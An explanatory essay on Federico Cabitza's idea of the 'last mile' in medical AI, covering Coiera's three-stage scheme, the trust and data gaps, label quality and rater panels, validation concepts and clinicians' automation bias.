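# Federico Cabitza on the "last mile" between medical AI development and clinical use

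## What Cabitza means by the last mile

Federico Cabitza is an Italian computer scientist who studies what happens when hospitals adopt artificial intelligence (AI). He trained as an engineer, took a doctorate in computer science in 2007 and is an associate professor at the University of Milano-Bicocca. His university profile, *Cabitza Federico Antonio Niccolo' Amedeo*, lists work with several Milan hospitals since 2016 and consulting for Deloitte Italia and Siemens Healthineers Italia. In February 2026 he became head of the digital health centre at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research foundation in Trento. He told FBK Magazine in *AI becoming "normal"* (2026) that he wants to move AI there from a series of pilot projects into ordinary practice.

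Much of Cabitza's work concerns the "last mile", the stage between an AI model performing well in tests and benefiting patients in routine care. Delivery and telephone companies use the phrase for the final stretch to a customer's door, which is short but expensive to cover. Cabitza adopted the term from another researcher and changed what it includes.

### From a model to a decision

A tool for predicting depression after childbirth shows what the stage involves. Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) describe the tool, which members of their team built, in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*. It estimates a pregnant woman's risk from 32 items in her medical record, such as earlier mental illness, complications and prescriptions. The tool uses a model, a formula whose weights a computer has tuned on past cases, known as the training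 data. Each case has a label, the answer the model should reach, which here is whether the woman went on to have postpartum depression. Developers treat the labels as correct when they tune and test the model, and call them the ground truth.

As an invented example, suppose the developers test such a model on 1,000 women, of whom 100 became depressed. If the model flags 90 of the 100, its sensitivity is 90 per cent. If it does not flag 810 of the other 900, its specificity is also 90 per cent. It has then flagged 180 women, half of whom did not become depressed. The real tool recommends a mental health referral when the risk exceeds 30 per cent. Raising that cut-off increases specificity but reduces sensitivity, and lowering it does the opposite. A summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen woman who became depressed above one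 who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; the team's first version reached 0.937. Software that gives such an estimate to a clinician, who still makes the decision, is called decision support.

None of these figures measures whether any woman received better care.

### Coiera's three miles

Enrico Coiera, a health informatics researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, built a scheme around that omission in *The Last Mile* (2019), dividing the development of medical AI into three stages. In the first mile, people acquire data, label them where necessary and clean them. In the middle mile, they develop algorithms on those data and test their technical performance. In the last mile, they embed an algorithm in real clinical processes and test its effect on real outcomes. His example of a technical success with doubtful value is software that reads thyroid scans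 for cancer as well as specialists do. Doctors already find and treat too many harmless thyroid cancers, so few patients need more accurate detection, and gentler management would help them more.

Coiera listed three last-mile problems, the first of which is measurement. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC describe how well a system completes its task, but a long chain of events separates that task from the patient's health. Success at an early step is necessary for success at later ones but does not guarantee it. AUC is also limited because it summarizes performance over every possible cut-off, while a clinic may use only a small range of them.

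The next issues are generalisation and calibration. A model's future performance depends on how closely new data match the old data, so a model developed in one population often performs worse in another and may need recalibration. A model's success can also make the new data differ from the old. If the women a depression model flags get early help and stay well, the model will appear to have been wrong about them.

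Coiera's third problem is local context. He treats an organisation as a network of people, processes and technologies. No two hospitals have the same network, and each network keeps changing, partly because of the new technology. The same software can therefore fit one hospital and clash with another.

### Two gaps in one mile

Ten weeks after Coiera's article appeared, Cabitza submitted a review of the concept with Andrea Campagner, of the Galeazzi orthopaedic institute in Milan, and the physician Clara Balsano, of the University of L'Aquila. In *Bridging the "last mile" gap between AI implementation and operation* (2020), they accept Coiera's starting point and ask for proof of benefit with real-world data and in real clinical settings. They then replace his list of problems with two chasms.

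One is the hiatus of human trust, which covers everything that stops a sound system from improving clinicians' decisions, "irrespective of its intrinsic accuracy". Examples include a screen that is hard to use, good advice that arrives late or gets lost among false alarms, prejudice against the machine, and the opposite attitude, over-reliance on it (automation bias). The name is a little misleading, because a late alert has nothing to do with trust and over-reliance is too much trust. The cases are grouped together because in each one doctors decide no better than before.

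The other is the hiatus of machine experience, "the difference between actual care, as experienced by doctors, and its codified representation" in data. A model learns about medicine only through such data. Cabitza and colleagues hold that developers are seldom fully justified in their usual assumption that their ground truth is truthful, reliable and representative of the patients the model will serve. Their abstract uses the term more practically, to mean a shortage of reliable and accurate training data. Hospitals can remedy a shortage, and most of the paper discusses six data concerns related to doing so. But no record can hold everything a doctor saw and heard, so the gap between care and its representation can narrow but not fully close.

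A hospital might install a depression model that had 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity on the hospital's own past records, and find a year later that no more women get timely treatment than before. In this example, part of the problem is how the model is used in the clinic. The alert appears after the patient has gone home. Midwives who have seen too many false alarms close it unread, and a junior doctor who sees a low score skips the usual questions about mood. These problems belong to the hiatus of human trust. Benda and colleagues recorded a mild real case when they showed a mock-up of their tool to health professionals. One of them saw a risk of 32 per cent, just over the cut-off, and did not know whether a nurse should call the obstetrician, the social worker or psychiatry.

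The rest of the problem comes from the patient records. Some past patients became depressed and told nobody, or were treated in another health system, so their records show no diagnosis and the training data labels them "healthy". The model has therefore learned to predict which women this hospital diagnoses, and it does that well. This is the hiatus of machine experience, and the test could not expose it because the test labels came from the same records. Keeping the two gaps apart is useful in practice because they need different fixes: better timing for the alerts nobody reads, and better labels for the women the model misses.

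Cabitza and colleagues call the trust gap the "most serious hindrance" to useful AI at the point of care, but they spend most of the paper on the data gap because they think it is neglected. They argue that specialists in machine learning and human-computer interaction were already working on trust, while most data scientists would deny that the data gap is a gap. They offer no count of papers or projects to support this, so it is an informed judgement from early 2020. Neglect is a sensible reason to choose a subject, but anyone who reads the long discussion of medical records as the main explanation for failed systems reverses the authors' ranking. The two gaps also interact. Once doctors trust a system built on bad data, its errors gain what Cabitza and colleagues call "the armor of algorithmic legitimacy", so a hospital that closes only the trust gap may leave its patients worse off.

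### Where the data belong

Coiera put the gathering and labelling of data in the first mile. The 2020 paper puts them in the last. Its authors never argue for the move in one place, but the premises are scattered through the text:

1. A model works in a hospital only so far as that hospital's data resemble the data behind the model. (Coiera makes the same point.)
2. Hospitals differ in what they record and how, and their habits drift over time.
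3. Developers must therefore fit a model to local records when it arrives, and refit it later.
4. Clinicians produce those records during the same care that the model should support.
5. So data production never ends while a model is in use, and when it goes wrong the last mile goes wrong.

The second and third premises have good recent support. Kukhareva, Gouripeddi and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI*, examined 23 American networks that pool electronic health records, and 34 studies that built models on them. Only a small subset of the models had reached prospective evaluation or clinical use. Kukhareva and colleagues report that models from national data do not transfer directly, because populations, documentation and workflows differ from place to place. The third premise is strong for some models and weak for others, though, because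 adaptation can mean anything from moving a cut-off to retraining on local data, and moving a cut-off needs far fewer local records. There is also a simpler reason to accept the conclusion, which applies even to a model that nobody refits. The depression tool reads a woman's current record each time it scores her, so if the record is out of date, the score will be too.

Even on this argument, some data problems belong to development rather than the last mile. If a distant team mislabelled its cases years before a hospital bought the model, the defect arose when the model was built, wherever the harm occurs.

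Using the term this broadly also makes it less useful. If data production, model fitting and bedside use all count as the last mile, little besides algorithm design remains outside it, and a manager who hears that a project failed "in the last mile" learns almost nothing about where to look. Cabitza and his coauthors add to the confusion by calling data governance, a hospital's overall policy for its data, the "last yard" of a path that starts at the bedside and ends where developers take in the data. That path runs from clinic to developer, the opposite direction to Coiera's last mile, and ends where his middle mile starts, so it corresponds to his first mile.

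Some writers find it useful to distinguish the "first mile" from the "last mile". Mazzoli, Varela-Lasheras and colleagues (2026), in *Nontraditional Data in Pandemic Preparedness and Response*, discuss mobile phone and social media data in epidemics, a field outside clinical AI. They separate first-mile problems of obtaining and harmonising data from last-mile problems of turning analysis into policy. They prescribe legal and technical frameworks for first-mile problems, and go-betweens who link scientists with officials for last-mile problems. Kukhareva and colleagues keep the last mile separate from data capture while recognising that it depends on capture. In their seven-step cycle, data capture is step one, local adaptation is step six and only step seven is the "last mile", but they trace barriers at every later step back to poor capture.

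Coiera's article challenges both sides because it ends by rejecting a linear path from development to clinical use. He argues that developers should gather data, build algorithms and work them into clinical routines in short, repeated cycles, and that AI should be "born deep within the network" where it will be used. Coiera and Liu (2022), in *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, later urged developers to improve whole workflows rather than narrow tasks such as diagnosis. In a cycle, the clinic that uses the model also supplies its data, which is what Cabitza wants to stress. But insisting that data belong in the last mile gains nothing, because a cycle has no last mile.

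The practical disagreement is therefore small, since both men want data from the place where the model will be used. The objection works against the phrase "last mile" alone, but not against the two hiatuses, which still direct a hospital to either its records or its clinics. Cabitza may have since returned towards the narrower sense. He told FBK Magazine in 2026 that translation often fails in the last mile, and listed integration, usability, maintenance, accountability, training and exception handling. He mentioned data governance separately, as one of three conditions for making AI routine. An interview answer is not a revised definition, but the list is closer to Coiera's sense of the term than to the 2020 paper's.

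### How others use the term now

Recent authors have kept the idea but changed where the last mile begins and ends. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, call it the "AI chasm", cite the 2020 paper among their sources for it, and start work on it before any model exists. They observed a two-person team in Wales that monitors nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and sends critical care specialists to about 15 incidents. They judged the first of the team's three decision steps the most promising place for software. In their view, studying the setting should determine whether to build anything at all. *Vision and convolutional transformers for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, a review, extends the "last-mile problem" to monitoring and retraining a model long after installation.

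Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* that the main barrier is now clinical integration rather than computation, and that it may differ between junior and senior clinicians. They tried an interactive risk-prediction tool with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. With the tool, the clinicians' mental workload fell and their confidence rose, but their diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same. The sample was too small to rule out a gain in accuracy. Still, the result does not close the hiatus of human trust as Cabitza defines it, because closing it requires better decisions, not just more confident ones.

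Benda and colleagues define the last-mile problem as accurate models either never reaching the clinic, or reaching it but failing to improve outcomes because of poor implementation. Their main addition is the patients' perspective. The 2020 paper describes the trust gap almost wholly through doctors, whereas Benda's team interviewed 18 patients as well as health professionals and developers. Patients wanted a professional to interpret the risk score for them, and some feared that a high score could get child protection services involved. Even if every doctor in a hospital trusted a system, it could still fail if that fear led women to withhold what they feel. Health professionals in the same study complained that nobody keeps charts up to date, so the data gap also appeared in a study of implementation.

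Legal compliance is harder to fit into either hiatus. In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) cite both Coiera's three problems and Cabitza's two hiatuses, and add legal compliance as a design consideration. They discuss a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke. If it only collects symptom questionnaires for a research registry, it stays outside the European Union's Medical Device Regulation. If it interprets the answers and suggests a treatment to the clinician, it generally falls into a class that needs clinical evidence and outside review. Such a chatbot could be unlawful to offer even if doctors trusted it and its data were excellent. The 2020 abstract allows this obstacle to be counted in the trust hiatus, which covers anything that hinders use at the point of care, but a category that broad is no longer specifically about trust. Marsfeldt and colleagues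 also question whether every health chatbot should be developed for clinical use, since some could help people as ordinary well-being apps that make no medical claims.

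## Data awareness and the quality of medical records

To narrow the hiatus of machine experience, Cabitza and colleagues call in their 2020 paper for "data awareness", a phrase they use in the title but never define. Their abstract lists it, with data hygiene, among the practices of data work, the recording, coding and coordinating tasks through which clinicians produce medical data. Elsewhere they want staff to know the consequences of poor data, doctors to know which fields of a form need the most care, and developers to stop assuming that labels are true. Across these uses, data awareness means that the people who record and use medical data pay attention to how the data are made and what happens when they are poor.

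Data awareness is easy to confuse with several related terms. Data quality is the fitness of the data for some use. Data hygiene is the habit of recording data carefully, which Cabitza and his coauthors compare to hand-washing. Data management keeps the information system and its data flows in working order, and data governance sets the policy for that work. In the depression example, a midwife who knows that a developer will read an empty diagnosis field as "healthy" has data awareness. If she therefore notes that nobody asked the woman about her mood, she is practising data hygiene.

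### How records mislead a model

The case for data awareness has five steps:

1. A model learns about patients only from recorded data.
2. Recording distorts what happened in care.
3. Developers usually treat the recorded labels as true.
4. The model therefore reproduces the distortions, and a test against the same labels does not expose them.
5. Because the output comes from a computer with a high score, clinicians may take it to be more objective than the records behind it.

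Most of the evidence for the second step comes from an earlier paper, *A giant with feet of clay* (Cabitza, Ciucci and Rasoini, 2017), which uses "information bias" as a collective name for the human influences that make data differ from what they are supposed to represent. Patients introduce some of this bias when they forget, play down or hide their symptoms, and doctors introduce some too. In a study of chest pain that the paper cites, cardiologists' diagnoses matched the reports of patients with monthly angina only 17 per cent of the time. The cardiologists recorded no angina for about a quarter of the patients who reported it daily or weekly.

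Coding adds further inconsistency. In a second study, three professional coders followed the same instructions to translate the contents of clinical research forms into one standard terminology. All three chose the same core concept 33 per cent of the time, only two agreed 44 per cent of the time, and each chose a different concept in the remaining 23 per cent. Official coding rules can also distort the data. American guidelines from 2011 told coders to enter a diagnosis that the doctor had called "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were established, so a developer who later uses the dataset cannot tell suspected diagnoses from established ones.

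The angina and coding studies show that the record keeps one version of events where there were several, which is enough for the second step. They don't establish who was right, and patients can be wrong about their own chest pain.

The evidence of disagreement between clinicians supports the 2020 paper's case much better than its headline error rate does. Cabitza and colleagues write that independent studies consistently find errors in about 5 per cent of medical records. One of the three works they cite concerns a disease surveillance system in Peru, so the figure may not describe hospital charts. It also fits poorly with their argument, because they count a dataset as reliable if it is 95 per cent accurate. If only 5 per cent of records contained errors, most hospitals' data would meet that standard.

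On the third step, Campagner, Ciucci and colleagues, including Cabitza, state in *Ground truthing from multi-rater labeling with three-way decision and possibility theory* (2021) that developers regularly assume labels are adequate, regardless of how many people made them or how skilled those people were. Cabitza, Campagner and Ciucci had given examples, which they admit are anecdotal, in *New Frontiers in Explainable AI* (2019). One prominent skin cancer study took expert diagnoses from public repositories without details of how many experts there were. A study of diabetic eye disease used 54 raters (people who label cases), but only 16 had graded enough repeated images for their consistency to be checked. The fifth step is a claim about clinicians' psychology, which no study of records can establish.

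### Six concerns and their remedies

The 2020 paper divides the work of improving records into six concerns. First, hospitals must agree on what to record and how to code it. Cabitza and colleagues are optimistic about coding because more hospitals now use mature standards such as SNOMED, a clinical terminology. But in the study where three coders fully agreed a third of the time, the coders were using SNOMED, so much of the problem remains even with a shared vocabulary.

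Cabitza and his co-authors propose taking special care over a short list of fields, on the principle that less but better data is more useful. To choose them, developers could train models on every available field and rank the fields by how much each helps to predict an outcome. Clinicians could review past cases and identify the data that were essential to proper or timely care in most of them, say 80 per cent.

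A short list also avoids treating every empty field as a defect. In a study of emergency trauma records, de Mul and Berg found that staff left some fields empty because "all is well" and there was nothing to write down. A rule that every record must be, for example, 90 per cent complete would penalise those gaps. *A giant with feet of clay* gives a more troubling example, in which a model for predicting heart disease used a missing body mass index as a sign of lower risk, apparently because doctors seldom recorded the index for patients who looked healthy. The prediction was sound as long as doctors kept that habit. If the hospital had told them to weigh everybody, the data would have become more complete, but the model could have become worse.

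Even with an agreed list and agreed codes, two clinicians may describe the same patient differently. The proposed remedy is a form for surgical data, adapted from *The elephant in the record* (2019), by Cabitza, Locoro and others. It shades each field red, with darker shades where clinicians agree less. To get the agreement scores, the hospital asks two or more clinicians to fill in the same fields independently, either once or at regular intervals. Surgeons can see from the shading where to be careful, but not which answer is correct. Cabitza and his coauthors offer the form as an idea to investigate and report no trial of whether it improves agreement.

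Data work can become excessive. Cabitza and his coauthors accept that doctors have limited time for paperwork and don't blame anyone for this. They suggest medical scribes, trained assistants who write the notes during the visit, or digital scribes, AI systems that transcribe the conversation and fill in the record for staff to check. They cite a randomised trial in which remote scribes reduced the documentation burden without affecting patient satisfaction. Neither result shows whether the notes were more accurate, which is what matters for training a model. Digital scribes also create a new need for data awareness, because if doctors approve the notes without reading them, mistakes enter the record with a doctor's signature and can become the next model's ground truth. For clinicians who still type, Cabitza and his coauthors suggest nudges like those that have improved hand hygiene, but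 concede that the effect may not last.

Poor recording tools are a related concern, because confusing screens cause errors and exhaust the people who use them. There is some evidence that better design helps AI directly. In a proof of concept limited to ankle X-rays, Pinto dos Santos and colleagues trained a deep learning system using data from structured reports that radiologists had written in routine work.

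Under data management, the paper identifies a lack of shared repositories of checked, anonymous data. As a remedy, it proposes professional cloud storage, which protects records against failure and against data poisoning, where an attacker adds bad cases to a training set. Cloud storage helps more with security than with sharing, because two hospitals can rent space from the same company without pooling their data.

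Governance comes last because the other remedies stop working over time without it. Hospitals need a policy for how data reach developers and how models are built, validated and updated. Without one, Cabitza and his coauthors expect the gap to reopen as clinical habits gradually change.

The European Health Data Space, an EU law on the use and reuse of health records, moves part of this governance above the level of the hospital. Hildebrandt (2023), in *'Ground Truthing' in the EHDS*, quotes the proposal for the law, which defined data quality as suitability for secondary use, meaning purposes beyond the patient's own care. The proposal also included a label to grade each dataset on a scale. The Joint Commission, an American body that accredits hospitals, defines quality by tasks such as identifying the patient and supporting the diagnosis. The two definitions can conflict, since a trauma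 chart with gaps that mean "all is well" may fully meet the ward's needs but earn a poor label. The final regulation entered into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on reuse are due to apply from March 2029.

### How many raters are enough?

A common way to get better labels is to ask several clinicians and take the majority answer. Cabitza and colleagues claim that labels reach 95 per cent accuracy only with perfect raters or with at least nine who are each about 85 per cent accurate.

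Five raters, not nine, are enough to pass the threshold if each is right 85 per cent of the time and they make their errors independently. With three raters, all are right with probability 0.85³, or 0.614, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 0.325, so the majority is right 93.9 per cent of the time. This rises to 97.3 per cent with five raters and 99.4 per cent with nine.

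The 2020 paper cites *A giant with feet of clay* for the number nine, but that paper contains no such calculation. It mentions nine only when describing another team's method, which accepts a label when a statistically significant majority supports it, "e.g., 9 experts out of 12". That rule sets how many members of a panel must agree, not how large a panel a hospital needs. Nine would be the right panel size for weaker raters, who are each correct about 75 per cent of the time.

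More seriously, doctors' errors are not independent. If 10 per cent of cases are deceptive, and each rater gets only 40 per cent of those right but 90 per cent of the rest, the raters' average accuracy is still 85 per cent, but they now tend to be wrong about the same cases.

| Raters | Independent, 85% accurate | Independent, 75% accurate | 85% on average, with deceptive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
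| 1 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 84.4% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 92.9% | 92.7% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 95.1% | 92.6% |

*The Elephant in the Machine* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2020) estimates that three raters add about eight percentage points to the accuracy of one, and that seven are enough for high accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Both estimates assume uncorrelated errors, which the paper says are seldom found. In the last column, no panel of any size reaches 95 per cent. Extra raters help with ordinary cases, but on deceptive ones they make a wrong majority more likely. Seven raters are therefore more than needed if errors are independent, and may be too few, or the number may be irrelevant, if they are not.

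### Measuring the labels

If the number of raters cannot guarantee good labels, a hospital needs to measure the quality of the labels it has. In *As if sand were stone*, Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2020) propose separate measures of accuracy and agreement, and a measure of how similar two datasets are.

Their accuracy measure, the "degree of fineness", is the expected share of final labels that match the correct ones. For a majority vote, it is the calculation above, extended to raters of unequal skill. The 2019 version was much stricter, because it gave the probability that the whole dataset was free of errors. A majority vote of nine independent raters, each 85 per cent accurate, would get 99.4 per cent of labels right on average, but would label all of 1,000 cases correctly less than 1 per cent of the time.

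Their agreement measure starts from inter-rater reliability, the extent to which clinicians label the same case the same way, beyond chance. The usual statistics, such as kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, estimate how often raters would agree by chance and then measure how much of the remaining possible agreement they reach. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely only on data that score above 0.8. In *The elephant in the record*, surgeons who described the same operation on a standard form did not reach that level, and doctors who read three heart tracings did not get above 0.6.

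The new measure, "weighted concordance", uses the raters' confidence to estimate how much of their agreement is due to chance. For each pair of raters, a disagreement counts as zero, and an agreement counts as the product of their two confidence levels, multiplied by the probability that the shared answer is correct. If two raters agree with confidence levels of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. If each is 81 per cent accurate on a yes-or-no question and they err independently, a shared answer is correct about 95 per cent of the time, so the agreement counts as 0.68. The score is the average over all pairs and cases. Unlike kappa, the measure can score a single case, so developers could train a model only on cases with firm agreement.

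Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza tried the measures on 13 radiologists at the Galeazzi institute in Milan. Each independently examined 417 knee scans from a Stanford University collection, judged whether a ligament or a meniscus was torn and stated how confident they were. Their judgements matched Stanford's reference labels 81 per cent of the time on average. Pairs of radiologists agreed on 82 per cent of judgements, but kappa and alpha were both 0.63, and weighted concordance was 0.57.

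Fineness correlated strongly (above 0.8) with the real accuracy of the majority labels across panels of different sizes, but it was consistently too high. The study attributes this to the assumption that error rates are constant and independent, since many radiologists misread the same difficult scans. Fineness is therefore useful as an optimistic upper limit on accuracy. Weighted concordance correlated less strongly with accuracy (0.46).

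Most hospitals have no outside reference like Stanford's, so the study also tested a substitute, which scores each radiologist against the majority of the others. This gave 87 per cent instead of 81. The study reports the difference as statistically insignificant, yet its 95 per cent confidence intervals, 80 to 82 and 86 to 88, do not overlap. Colleagues with similar training share mistakes, and a comparison among them counts those mistakes as correct answers. The Stanford labels may have errors too, so the 81 per cent figure also depends on how accurate they are.

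Fineness also assumes that each case has one correct label, which Cabitza has elsewhere given reasons to doubt. *A giant with feet of clay* calls it a conceptual error to treat every minority label as a mistake, and raises the possibility that 3 experts out of 12 might see something the others cannot. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, later described majority voting in general as often problematic. Whether a case has one correct label depends on the question. A ligament is torn or it is not, even if the scan is unclear, whereas the line between low mood and mild depression may have no exact position. Developers can allow for both possibilities by keeping the proportion of votes, so that a case labelled positive by seven of nine raters enters training as 78 per cent positive.

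### Do label errors matter?

An appendix to *As if sand were stone* restates a 1988 theorem that could support an objection to all this effort. If labels are wrong at random, at a rate η below one half, a model can still learn the right rule from them, but the number of cases it needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². With one rater of 85 per cent accuracy, η is 0.15 and the model needs about twice as many cases as it would with perfect labels. With nine such raters working independently, it needs only about 2 per cent more, but each case takes nine times the work to label. By this formula, a hospital that can collect 9,000 judgements would do better to label 9,000 different cases once than 1,000 cases nine times each.

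The theorem applies only when errors are random, but errors in medical records often follow a pattern. The depression model's false "healthy" labels all belong to women the hospital did not diagnose, and another 10,000 records from the same hospital would repeat the pattern. *A giant with feet of clay* describes a similar case, carpal tunnel syndrome, which is a compressed nerve in the wrist. Orthopaedic surgeons commonly diagnose it by physical examination and neurologists by a nerve test, so a model trained on one specialty's labels learns that specialty's standard, however many patients are in the data.

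Faulty labels also do harm in testing, where more training data cannot average them out. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 98 per cent against labels that are themselves 85 per cent accurate. They put its actual accuracy at about 83 per cent, which is 0.98 × 0.85. That calculation makes sense only if the errors are systematic. If 15 per cent of the test labels on a yes-or-no question were wrong at random, even a perfect model would agree with only about 85 per cent of them. A model that scores 98 per cent must therefore have learned to predict the mistakes. The sensible compromise is to label training cases cheaply where errors look random, and to reserve expert panels for the test set.

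General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text and depend little on any one hospital's labels, so the first step of Cabitza's argument is much weaker for them than for the models he had in mind in 2017. But a hospital that wants to know whether such a model works for its patients must still compare the model's answers with labels that somebody made. The model also has to read the hospital's records. *A giant with feet of clay* places information bias "above all" in the input data, during prediction as well as training. If a chart omits a woman's low mood, a chatbot reading it lacks that information just as the depression tool does.

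## Trust, workflow and clinical context

Even a model trained on excellent records does not help patients until somebody acts on its output. Cabitza therefore treats people, work practices, organisation and software as one sociotechnical system, and holds that the value of a clinical AI tool arises in use and is not a property of the model. Coiera makes a similar point about local context. Cabitza and the French physician Jean-David Zeitoun developed the sociotechnical view into an account of how to test medical AI.

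### Judging the object or its consequences

Cabitza and Zeitoun (2019), in *The proof of the pudding*, contrast two approaches to validation. The "objectivistic" approach treats an AI system as an object with properties, such as accuracy, that can be measured in a laboratory. The "consequentialist" approach treats the system as inseparable from its use and examines how it affects clinicians' work and patients' health. Computer scientists mostly take the objectivistic approach, but Cabitza and Zeitoun want medicine to insist on the consequentialist one.

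They reason that decision support affects patients only through what clinicians do with it, which depends on things outside the model, such as when the advice arrives and what the ward can offer. The advice also changes how clinicians work, because a doctor who gets very accurate advice may stop looking for other evidence. Measuring the software alone therefore cannot settle whether a hospital should use it.

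How much the clinical setting matters depends on how much hospitals differ. Drugs also work only if patients take them, yet a drug's benefit usually carries over from one hospital to the next. Cabitza and Zeitoun sometimes suggest that AI is fundamentally different, calling success "more a social and situated achievement than a technical, objective and transferrable property". But they also want developers to replicate good results in several hospitals before others adopt a system, which would be pointless if success did not transfer at all. The weaker claim that accuracy contributes to a system's value but does not determine it is easier to defend.

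### Four kinds of validity

Cabitza and Zeitoun divide validity into four kinds, which two questions separate.

| | In one setting | In many settings |
|---|---|---|
| **The system alone** | Statistical validity | Pragmatic validity |
| **The system in use** | Relational validity | Ecological validity |

Statistical validity means the system meets a numerical threshold, usually the score of the best existing algorithm, on cases its developers did not use to train or tune it. Relational validity is how well physicians can relate to the system, attach clinical meaning to its advice and fit it into their routines. Pragmatic validity means the system performs well with real-world data and in real-world conditions. Ecological validity means it fits the network of people who work with it, in many places, and continues to do more good than harm. Ecological validity includes effects on staff, such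 as their skills, career prospects and pay.

Cabitza and Zeitoun define pragmatic validity inconsistently. They call it external statistical validity, but they also write that every kind of validity except the statistical depends on how practitioners interact with the system, and that physicians must take part in assessing it. A test of the software on another hospital's records would satisfy the first description but not the second.

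Their example of the gap between accuracy and usefulness is Pythia, a model that predicts complications after surgery from a patient's age, race, sex, medication and other illnesses. At a sensitivity of 75 per cent, one flagged patient in three has a complication within 30 days. If 100 of 1,000 surgical patients have complications, Pythia flags 75 of them and misses 25. It also flags 150 patients who have no complications, for a total of 225.

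Cabitza and Zeitoun write that the two flagged patients without a complication would receive unnecessary and potentially harmful treatment, but that depends on how the ward responds to a flag. If each flag leads to a ten-minute medication review, the 150 extra reviews take 25 hours and do little harm. If each flag postpones an operation, 150 people who would have recovered normally wait longer for surgery. Acting on flags is worthwhile only if the average benefit to a patient who would have a complication is more than twice the average harm to one who would not. With the same model, a medication review probably meets this condition, but a postponement may not. A model with fewer false alarms would make either response more worthwhile.

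### Why clinicians ignore good advice or follow bad advice

Some causes of the hiatus of human trust are faults in how a system delivers its advice, such as late advice, false alarms and bad interfaces. A hospital can often fix these without changing anyone's opinion of AI. If it doesn't, they can produce distrust, as in the example of the midwives who close the depression model's alerts without reading them.

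Prejudice against the machine is distrust that persists however accurate the system is, but some distrust is reasonable, and a campaign to increase trust would be the wrong response to it. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) reviews 22 long-term studies of such tools in use and reports that professionals relied less on a tool when they realised that it left out relevant information, such as visual cues.

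Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten cases, to build confidence, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20, and very experienced radiologists' from 82 to 46.

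Cabitza and colleagues also list complacency, a loss of vigilance in which a clinician stops checking because the system usually works. A second experiment in Sánchez's review suggests a similar effect. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. Both experiments contained many more AI errors than a working clinic would see, so they show that clinicians are susceptible, but not how often patients are harmed as a result.

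Distrust and over-reliance need different remedies. Suppose that in 100 cases an AI system is right in 90 and a doctor working alone is right in 80. In 16 cases only the system is right, and in six only the doctor is. A doctor who ignores the system gets 80 right, one who always follows it gets 90, and one who could tell good advice from bad would get 96. Evidence that the system is accurate may help the doctor who ignores it, but it won't help the doctor who always follows it get those six cases right. General warnings about AI errors might help with some of the six, but they could also lead the doctor to reject correct advice in some of the 16.

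The example also qualifies Cabitza and Zeitoun's remark that a more accurate system is not necessarily better, because doctors may rely on it too much. Always following the system makes decisions worse on average only where doctors alone would decide better than the system. This can happen with unusual patients, or in a hospital whose data the model handles badly.

Training may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. In a trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

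Some doctors may also follow advice they believe is wrong. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To overrule the tool, the doctor must document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that time pressure and institutional constraints, as well as automation bias, reduce human oversight to a formality. A doctor in that position needs less paperwork or more time rather than training about AI.

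### Advice before or after the decision

Two hospitals can run the same model on similar patients but show doctors its advice at different times. At one, doctors might see the advice as soon as they open a case. At the other, they might record their own judgement first, then see the advice and have the chance to change their minds. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025), which Cabitza co-wrote, calls the AI-first arrangement "Ram" and the human-first one "Hound".

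In the 100 cases above, AI-first doctors who simply follow the advice get 90 right. Human-first doctors can compare the advice with their own opinion, but they may also defend that opinion. If they switch to the model's answer in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, they gain eight cases and lose three, and get 85 right. If the comparison helps them accept 12 of the 16 good corrections and reject five of the six bad ones, they get 91 right. The order changes the result even though the model is the same, but asking the doctor first is better only if it helps the doctor recognise bad advice.

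In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (2025), Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues asked ten dental specialists to diagnose mouth lesions from photographs before seeing an AI system's answer. One version of the screen showed all the information at once, while the other revealed it in stages to encourage reflection and reduce over-reliance. The staged version increased reliance, with "weight of advice", a measure of how far people move from their own answer towards the adviser's, rising from 0.10 to 0.14. One participant said that it seemed "to have a machine that thinks".

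Ten people are too few to establish such an effect, and Turchi and colleagues don't claim to have established it. They concluded that their experiment was too unlike clinical work, because participants would normally ask about smoking or braces and would consult an AI system only on difficult cases.

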